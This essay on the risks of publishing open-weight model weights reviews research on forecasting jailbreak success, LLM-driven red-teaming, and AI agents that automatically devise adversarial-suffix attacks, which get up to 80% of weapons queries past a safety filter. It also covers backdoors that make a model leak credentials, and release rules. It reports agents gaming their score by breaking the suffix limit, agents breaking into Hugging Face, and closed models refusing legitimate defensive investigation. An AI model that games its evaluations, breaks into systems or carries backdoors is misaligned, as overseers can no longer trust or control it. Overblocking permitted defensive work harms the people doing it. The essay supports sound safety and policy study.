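With the invented values *a* = 4 and *b* = 0.25, an attack succeeds about 2% of the time with one attempt, 28% with 100, 49% with 1,000 and 67% with 10,000. A tester who stopped at 1,000 attempts could calculate the 67% without making the other 9,000. When the researchers fitted the curve to 1,000 attempts on real models and predicted the result of 7,200 or 10,000, they missed by 4.6 percentage points on average. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models that proved most vulnerable, and underestimating an attack is more dangerous than overestimating it.

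#### Why the curve appears, and when it doesn't

The curve is surprising at first, because for any single request the chance that every attempt fails should shrink much faster. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. A request with *p* = 10% is almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts. A request with *p* = 0.01% has only a 1% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, and a 63% chance within 10,000.

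Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the slow curve comes from averaging over many requests. The easy ones succeed early, and a small group with a tiny *p* keeps the average rising slowly. They proved that, under mild conditions, the formula holds for large numbers of attempts only if the share of requests with *p* below a threshold shrinks in a particular way as the threshold approaches 0.

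Llama 3 8B Instruct was the exception. Its success rate rose faster than the formula predicts because every request in the test set succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average down. A developer relying on the formula would have underestimated the attack on this model.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the formula more generally. He argues that the exponent *b* drifts as attempts accumulate, because very hard requests are scarcer than the formula requires. The success rate would then climb faster than a forecast with a fixed *b*, which fits the underestimates that Hughes and colleagues saw. His alternative describes each model with five numbers. Fitted to 100 altered versions of each request, it predicted the results for 10,000. He tested it on models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the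 embeddings, which requires access to the weights. In most of his experiments he drew 300 answers to each altered version, so the forecast took 30,000 answers per request, more than the attack he was forecasting.

These forecasts assume that attempts don't build on earlier results, so Biroli excludes attacks that do, such as the search for adversarial suffixes. Combining attacks can also make a forecast unreliable. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied another published extrapolation method, by Feng and colleagues, to a combined attack. The method assumes that success probabilities follow one smooth distribution across requests. That assumption did not hold, because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others rarely or never.

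Hughes and colleagues found that altered requests had succeeded 56% of the time after 500 attempts on GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for repeating the plain request. A curve fitted to plain repetition would have predicted almost none of that success. When they combined their attack with many-shot prompting, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274. Both techniques were known, but a tester would have had to try them together to learn how the success rate rose with more attempts.

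#### Forecasting the worst query

A model may behave well in a test of 1,000 queries and still give dangerous help once people have sent it millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured the probability that each query gets the dangerous answer, as Anthropic had done for many-shot prompting, then studied how the highest probability in a batch grows as the batch gets larger.

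They found that −log *p* for the worst query falls as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of getting the dangerous answer (−log *p* ≈ 13.8), and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (−log *p* ≈ 9.2). That is a fall of one third, so −log *p* should fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

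For the main experiments, another model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict results for 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method relies on the ten highest probabilities in the test, so its forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be sampled. Most of these experiments tracked one exact harmful sentence, but a smaller test that looked for a key word anywhere in the answer gave encouraging results.

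Jones and colleagues assume that people will send the same kinds of query after release as the tester did, and that attackers won't adapt. They suggest that a developer could keep refining the forecast by monitoring real use, but a developer can do this only if it hosts the model.

### Forecasting stronger attackers

The models that attackers can use against a frozen model keep improving. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much that matters in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They had one language model write jailbreaks for another and, in most cases, revise them based on the target's replies. They first fine-tuned the attackers not to refuse. They then ran four such attacks on more than 600 attacker-target pairs, allowing up to 25 attempts per request, and recorded the best result for each pair.

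They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge and reasoning test, as a rough measure of ability. Each score *s*, written as a fraction, becomes log(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)), called the logit, which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as the score nears 100%. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. For most targets the results followed

logit(attack success rate) = *k* × gap + *c*

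with median values of 1.73 for *k* and −0.79 for *c*. If a frozen model scores 50%, the formula predicts that an attacker scoring 30% will succeed with about 9% of requests. An attacker that scores 50% will succeed with about 31%, one that scores 70% with 66%, and one that scores 90% with 95%.

Panfilov and colleagues tested the curve on targets not used to fit it. A curve from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for hosted reasoning models from OpenAI and Google. They also used the median curve to predict that human red teamers will become less effective against future models, assuming that people score 89.8% and later models score higher. The same formula implies that an existing model becomes easier to attack as attackers improve, so they advise re-testing existing systems whenever somebody releases a substantially stronger open-weight model.

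Four of the 29 targets, the three Llama 2 chat models and Llama 3 8B, resisted much better than the formula predicts, possibly because of their unusually heavy safety training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Llama 2's resistance to persuasion did not extend to fine-tuning or ablation.

The forecast also assumes that attack methods stay much the same. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attacks shift the whole curve, so a less capable attacker can succeed against the same target. They acknowledge that special training might turn a modest model into a much better attacker without raising its MMLU-Pro score, though attackers trained against one target have often worked poorly on newer ones. The curve also applies mainly to services built on open-weight models, not to downloaded copies.

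Panfilov and colleagues note that people found some effective strategies that automated methods had not found on their own, including multi-turn attacks, asking about a harmful act in the past tense, and splitting a request into pieces. Once known, these strategies worked across many models.

### Setting AI agents to invent attacks

*Claudini* (2026) describes a more ambitious search, in which AI agents write the attack software itself. An agent such as Claude Code was given more than 30 published methods for finding adversarial suffixes, their results, and a program that scored any new method under a fixed computing budget. The agent proposed a method, wrote and ran the code, read the score and tried again, without a person directing each step. A developer could run the same loop on a model before publishing it.

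One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe so that other software can block the unsafe ones. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful query, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method got 47.5% of these past the filter. Methods from two independent runs of the agent got 75% and 80% past it.

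In another experiment, the agents practised on three small models, including Llama 2 7B, by finding suffixes that make a model output a random string of tokens. The researchers then used the resulting methods on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained to resist prompt injection and which the agents had never attacked. The best methods made it output a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best earlier method succeeded in 82% of cases, after 100 rounds of automatic tuning for each candidate.

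These large gains came from old ideas. *Claudini* reports observing no "fundamental algorithmic novelty". The agents mostly merged two or three published methods and then adjusted the settings. The few new ideas were ways to restart a stuck search, and one of those adapted a general optimisation method that was already in textbooks in 2003. Two of the strongest agents, built on models from different companies, independently arrived at the same combination of methods.

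An extra experiment came close to testing whether agents could have made the field's progress themselves. The researchers gave two agents only the original suffix search of July 2023, along with internet access, and asked them to improve it. Both did much worse than they had with the full library. One found a later published method online, but its best score was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the library (lower is better). The other mostly adjusted the original's settings and ended at 6.03, compared with 1.06. This suggests that the agents relied heavily on work people had already published.

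Agents also found ways to raise their scores without improving the attack. One lengthened the suffix beyond the permitted limit and searched for random seeds that happened to score well. Its gains disappeared on new queries. Another copied the required output into its starting text, which the rules allowed but which did not improve the search.

*Claudini* presents its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, and attributes the absence of new ideas partly to a set-up that made the agents run a complete attack to test each idea. A looser set-up might do better, but every method also had to take a model and return a suffix, so the agents could not have discovered ablation or any other class of attack that changes the weights. Searching for new classes would mean giving agents the whole model and a broad goal, such as getting harmful answers by any means. Testers would then have to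 compare very different attacks without a convenient score like the one used here.

This kind of search is still very useful to developers. *Claudini* argues that a defence should have to survive it before anyone believes claims about that defence, and the re-tests of earlier defences support this. But attackers can also run the search on a downloaded model, using agents that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

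### A cipher whose designers already knew the attack

In cryptography, the designers of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) prepared for an attack long before the public knew of it. IBM developed the cipher around 1974, and the US government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. In 1990, researchers outside government and IBM began publishing a powerful method of attack called differential cryptanalysis, and DES proved unusually resistant to it. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that the IBM team, which included Coppersmith, knew the method by 1974 under another name and designed the cipher to withstand it.

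DES mixes a message with a secret key over 16 rounds, using a set of small lookup tables. The attack encrypts two messages and follows the difference between them. Suppose part of one message is 0110, the same part of the other is 0011, and the key is 1010. Combining each with the key, by writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match, gives 1100 and 1001. These differ in the same places as the original messages did, so the key doesn't affect the difference. An attacker who can predict how the tables will change a difference can follow it through the rounds and work backwards to the key.

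The IBM team therefore chose tables that made differences hard to predict. Each table would turn a given input change into any particular output change at most a quarter of the time. The team also arranged the connections so that, in nearly all cases, a difference had to pass through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round, or about 19 tables over 12 rounds. The chance of correctly predicting the change at all 19 is less than one in 200 billion. They added a special restriction for the one arrangement that escaped this rule.

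Biham and Shamir, who made the attack famous, estimated that using it to break DES would require the machine holding the key to encrypt about 1.6 × 10^14 messages of the attacker's choosing. They were outsiders, so the claim that the defence worked doesn't rest on Coppersmith's word alone.

IBM kept its reasons secret after talking to the US National Security Agency, because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack. An AI developer can likewise prepare for an attack that only its own researchers know. Anthropic knew about many-shot prompting before telling anyone else, but the training it tried only delayed the attack. IBM had a defence as well as advance knowledge, and its opponents could not rewrite the tables inside the target's machine.

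The DES team did not foresee linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui developed shortly before Coppersmith wrote. It needs less text than the differential attack and does not require the attacker to choose that text. One of IBM's design rules helped against it by keeping each digit that came out of a table from depending too simply on the digits that went in. A stronger version of the rule, covering combinations of output digits, would have helped more, but as far as Coppersmith could recall it was not among the design criteria. DES survived this attack too, in the sense that trying every possible key was still easier. For later ciphers, Coppersmith recommended larger tables and more rounds, which make both attacks harder.

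## How can a release decision allow for later attacks?

Coppersmith advised designers of later ciphers to use larger tables and more rounds, so that the ciphers would be stronger than the known attacks required. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights can similarly assume that attackers will improve and leave a safety margin. European and American guidance already recommends this but lets developers decide how large the margin should be.

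### What the rules require

The most detailed text is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose effects could spread across the EU. Signing is voluntary, and companies can instead show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules, including by recalling models, was due to start on 2 August 2026.

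Signatories define tiers of risk by what a model can do, then decide whether the risk is acceptable. When deciding, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for "capability improvements after the time of assessment", tests that failed to draw out everything the model could do, and safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

This wording describes outcomes rather than particular techniques, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the margin only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and the Code sets no minimum size or method of calculation. Signatories explain their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees at most a summary.

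The requirement on safeguards is harder to meet. They must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the company distributes the model. For a downloadable model, no published safeguard clearly meets that standard even against known attacks. Signatories must also report the model's risks when "fully elicited". The glossary describes elicitation as measuring the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", but gives no time frame. A company could reasonably take this to mean attained with today's methods, although people may use copies of the model for years.

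*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is more explicit about the future. It suggests that the margin "could incorporate how threat actors may continue to acquire new knowledge" after release about misusing or augmenting a model and getting round its safeguards. It recommends a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. It also asks testers to consider what might become public about defeating the safeguards, and whether the developer could fix such flaws quickly, which is impossible in copies already downloaded.

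These are suggestions in a voluntary document. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the document as a second draft, open for comment until 15 March 2025, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. OpenAI postponed that release in July 2025 for more safety testing, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations. They also write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI's test allowed for some improvement by attackers, but only with the methods OpenAI had in 2025.

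### Leaving a margin below the danger threshold

Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to publish if it can complete 70% of a certain set of tasks. With its refusals removed and the best available tools, the model completes 55%. The time that this margin buys is

months = (threshold − measured score − what the test missed) ÷ gain per month

The table uses invented rates of improvement, because nobody has measured how quickly a frozen model's worst case grows.

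| Gain per month | Months bought if the test missed nothing | Months bought if the test missed 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 30 | 20 |
| 1 point | 15 | 10 |
| 3 points | 5 | about 3 |

Gains are also unlikely to arrive evenly. A better search tool might add ten points in a week after a year without change. A test can also miss large gains. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues achieved a relative gain of more than 40% on hacking puzzles in eight hours. If a test had missed a gain of 40%, the score would rise from 55% to 77%, and the margin would be gone in a day.

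A safety margin measured while the model still refuses harmful requests is of little use, because removing the refusals can increase the model's effective capability many times over.

NIST also recommends allowing for later attacks by helping the testers. If they have less time or money than a real attacker, the developer can give them extra access to the model, or divide a complex task into pieces and let them attempt each one. This raises the measured score and makes the remaining margin more accurate. However, extra help makes up for a lack of resources, and it is a poor substitute for a method that doesn't exist yet.

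Developers could replace the invented rates with measured ones. The Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties that a margin should reflect. Open-weight models are unusually well suited to checking this, because the weights tested in 2025 are still available and unchanged. Someone could attack gpt-oss with the best methods of 2026, compare the scores with OpenAI's, and divide the difference by the number of months between the two tests. Results from a few models would give a rough range, though the effect of the next technique could still fall outside it.

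The main objection to a margin is that it eventually runs out, while copies of the model remain available. A ten-month margin is useful only if people spend that time preparing. NIST mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing vulnerable infrastructure, both of which would make the same model less dangerous. These defences in effect raise the threshold at which a model becomes dangerous, so a margin could last indefinitely if they improve as fast as attacks do. A wide margin also has an immediate drawback, since people lose the use of a model that might never have become dangerous.

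### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer a model on its own servers first and publish the weights later. The Code lists "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially" as an example of a safeguard, and NIST suggests the same approach.

Delaying a release gives other people time to publish new techniques, which the developer can try on the weights before releasing them. If Meta had kept Llama 2-Chat on its own servers for eleven months, it could have tested all six techniques that researchers published in that time. But researchers developed some of those techniques on Llama 2-Chat, so holding it back might have delayed the techniques too.

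A hosted stage mainly reveals attacks that people can carry out by typing. Only one of the six techniques, many-shot prompting, was of that kind. To learn about the others, a developer has to give outsiders more access without giving them everything, and Casper and colleagues discuss several ways of doing so:

- The developer can let customers fine-tune the hosted model. Normally a provider would check their training data for harmful material. A developer using the service as a rehearsal for release would probably leave the data unrestricted, so that malicious customers had little reason to disguise it and their behaviour would be more realistic.
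- The developer can split the model, so that some layers run on the user's machine and others on a server. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this gets for large models. Sending data back and forth also slows the model down.
- The developer can release an encrypted model and keep the exclusive ability to encrypt inputs for it. Present methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, which is thousands of times smaller than a leading chatbot.

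Vetted outsiders could also test the full weights under an agreement. This would best simulate attacks after release, but a single leak would effectively release the model. Signatories to the Code therefore have to protect the weights against theft until they publish them.

Staged release can improve the release decision, and it gives defenders some time. But after the last stage, the developer can respond to a new technique no better than if it had published the weights on the first day.

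### Comparing with models already available

Another argument for publishing a model is that attackers already have something about as good. NIST calls the additional risk from a model "marginal risk" and recommends measuring it against the tools already available, including existing models. OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it decided to release gpt-oss.

The argument that a new model adds little to the existing danger holds up surprisingly well against attacks invented after its release. Refusal-direction ablation worked on all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tried. A technique like that makes every available model more dangerous, but it leaves the difference between a new model and its rivals roughly unchanged. A developer who released a model because it added little danger would still be right about that, even without having known about ablation.

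However, some techniques affect one model more than another. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards made more difference in larger models. Attacks can also target a component that older models don't have. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, in the built-in memory that newer models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash use to recall what they learned. Their attack changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters. A comparison made before anyone knew of such an attack would not have counted the memory as a weakness.

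Özcan and colleagues object instead that the comparison is "a moving target", because each release raises the standard by which developers judge the next one. Suppose that the best open-weight model scores 50, and that every developer publishes if its model scores no more than three points above the best one available. The top score could reach 71 after seven releases and 80 after ten, although no developer added more than three points. A fixed limit of 70 would have prevented the seventh release.

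Each of those developers would have had a fair point, because withholding a model that scores 68 prevents very little when anyone can download a rival's model with the same score. But the problem is collective, and a company can't solve it by judging only its own contribution. Applying a fixed limit as well as the comparison would stop the drift, provided that most developers observed the same limit. Özcan and colleagues also object that OpenAI made its judgement under an internal framework without external oversight, so outsiders had to trust the company.

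The Code allows a restricted form of the comparison. A signatory can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which reduces some of the signatory's duties. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or its risks must have passed a full assessment. The signatory must also know it well enough to have assessed it, so a rival's model with undisclosed training details may not qualify. The new model's scores must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, although signatories may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. A reference model can also lose its status, perhaps because a later technique shows that its risks are unacceptable. These conditions slow the drift, but minor increases could still add up.

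One company's decision to publish a model's weights can also relax the rules for other companies' closed models. Signatories don't have to follow the Code's rules on protecting weights if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This is sensible, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### Testing published models again

The Code requires signatories to update their report to the AI Office if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their case for release. Its examples of such changes include new tools, more computing power while the model runs, and better evaluation methods. A powerful new attack technique would probably qualify. Signatories must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, so a company could name a condition such as outsiders fine-tuning the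 model past a certain score.

This covers attacks that become known after release, but it leaves gaps for older models. Signatories must send updates every six months only for their most capable models, and only if those models' capabilities, tendencies or uses of tools have changed. The duty to monitor a model ends when the company stops offering it, which is odd for a downloadable model because copies remain in use after the company removes the official source.

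Developers also have little commercial reason to look for new weaknesses in a model they released two years ago. Governments may be better placed to do this, and they don't need the developer's cooperation if the weights are public. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, as NIST reports. Such an agency could re-run a standard set of attacks on the most widely used models whenever a new technique appears. Academic researchers could do the same with public toolkits such as TamperBench.

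Testing every variant would be much harder. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of models with many different designs have been published, and that attacks involving fine-tuning need a lot of computing power. Hosting sites already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. A sensible compromise might be to test the main original models thoroughly, since variants usually inherit their abilities.

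Companies that use an open-weight model may also receive a copy that somebody has altered. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented graphics chip, and that the model leaked a project's login details when the trigger appeared. Re-testing the original model would not reveal the backdoor in this copy. In joint guidance that Help Net Security also describes, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file matches the published one. They argue that behavioural testing can't replace this check because testing a model establishes "only how it behaves".

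#### What a bad result can change

If re-testing shows that a published model has become dangerous, the developer can take down the official file, but nobody can collect the copies on private computers, even though the Code mentions withdrawing or recalling a model. NIST more realistically asks developers to plan how misuse will inform later decisions, "especially when reducing access to the model may not be possible". A bad result can still warn businesses that run the model, help governments decide which defences are urgent, and stop other developers from using the model as a safe standard for comparison.

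The same reasoning supports publishing research on attacks. Kuo and colleagues could train models to resist ablation only because Arditi and colleagues had described it. Casper and colleagues note that releasing DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model. NIST encourages developers to pay people who report flaws and to protect them from legal action.

But the fixes go to future models and hosted ones, while the attack also works on every old copy. Under the Code, when an outside evaluator finds a flaw, a signatory normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days, although it can ask for longer if publishing would materially increase the risk. That may be enough time to protect a hosted model, but the developer can't repair downloaded copies however long the delay. The harm from publication depends on what attackers could already do. Another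 way of removing refusals probably adds little, but the case for secrecy would be stronger for a technique that made the model much more capable.

### Withholding the weights above a certain capability

The simplest precaution is not to publish models that are capable enough to be dangerous without their safeguards. This precaution doesn't depend on refusals, so a new way of removing them doesn't weaken it. It also lets the developer publish the model later, whereas a release can't be reversed.

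Keeping the weights private also lets a company see what its users are doing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. A company could not do this for a model running on users' own computers.

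The case against withholding weights is also strong. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks. CBS News reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models. Their safeguards blocked the work because it looked like an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Some signatories sell open-weight models or the hardware that runs them, but the Hugging Face example supports their argument whatever their motives.

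Open weights also help people outside security. Özcan and colleagues mention startups, teachers and governments that would otherwise have no access to such tools, and independent researchers who can study the models directly. Casper and colleagues add that open weights spread power more widely. A limit that only a few companies observed would lose these benefits and achieve little, because users could switch to a rival's model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its open-weight Kimi K3 already outperforms some leading closed models on certain tasks, though it still trails the best overall.

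Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course, with stricter conditions as models become more capable. In high-stakes fields, some weights might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. They compare this to restricted medical databases but accept that it would need careful new design. The comparison has a limit, because a single verified user who shares the weights can make them available to everyone. Governments can't easily undo that. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

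Wherever developers set the limit, they have to decide how far ahead to look. The Code requires signatories to act before going ahead if they can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will "soon" become unacceptable. Looking only that far ahead seems about right for a hosted model, since the company can reconsider every few months. But a company can decide only once whether to publish a model's weights, and that decision lasts for as long as anyone keeps a copy.
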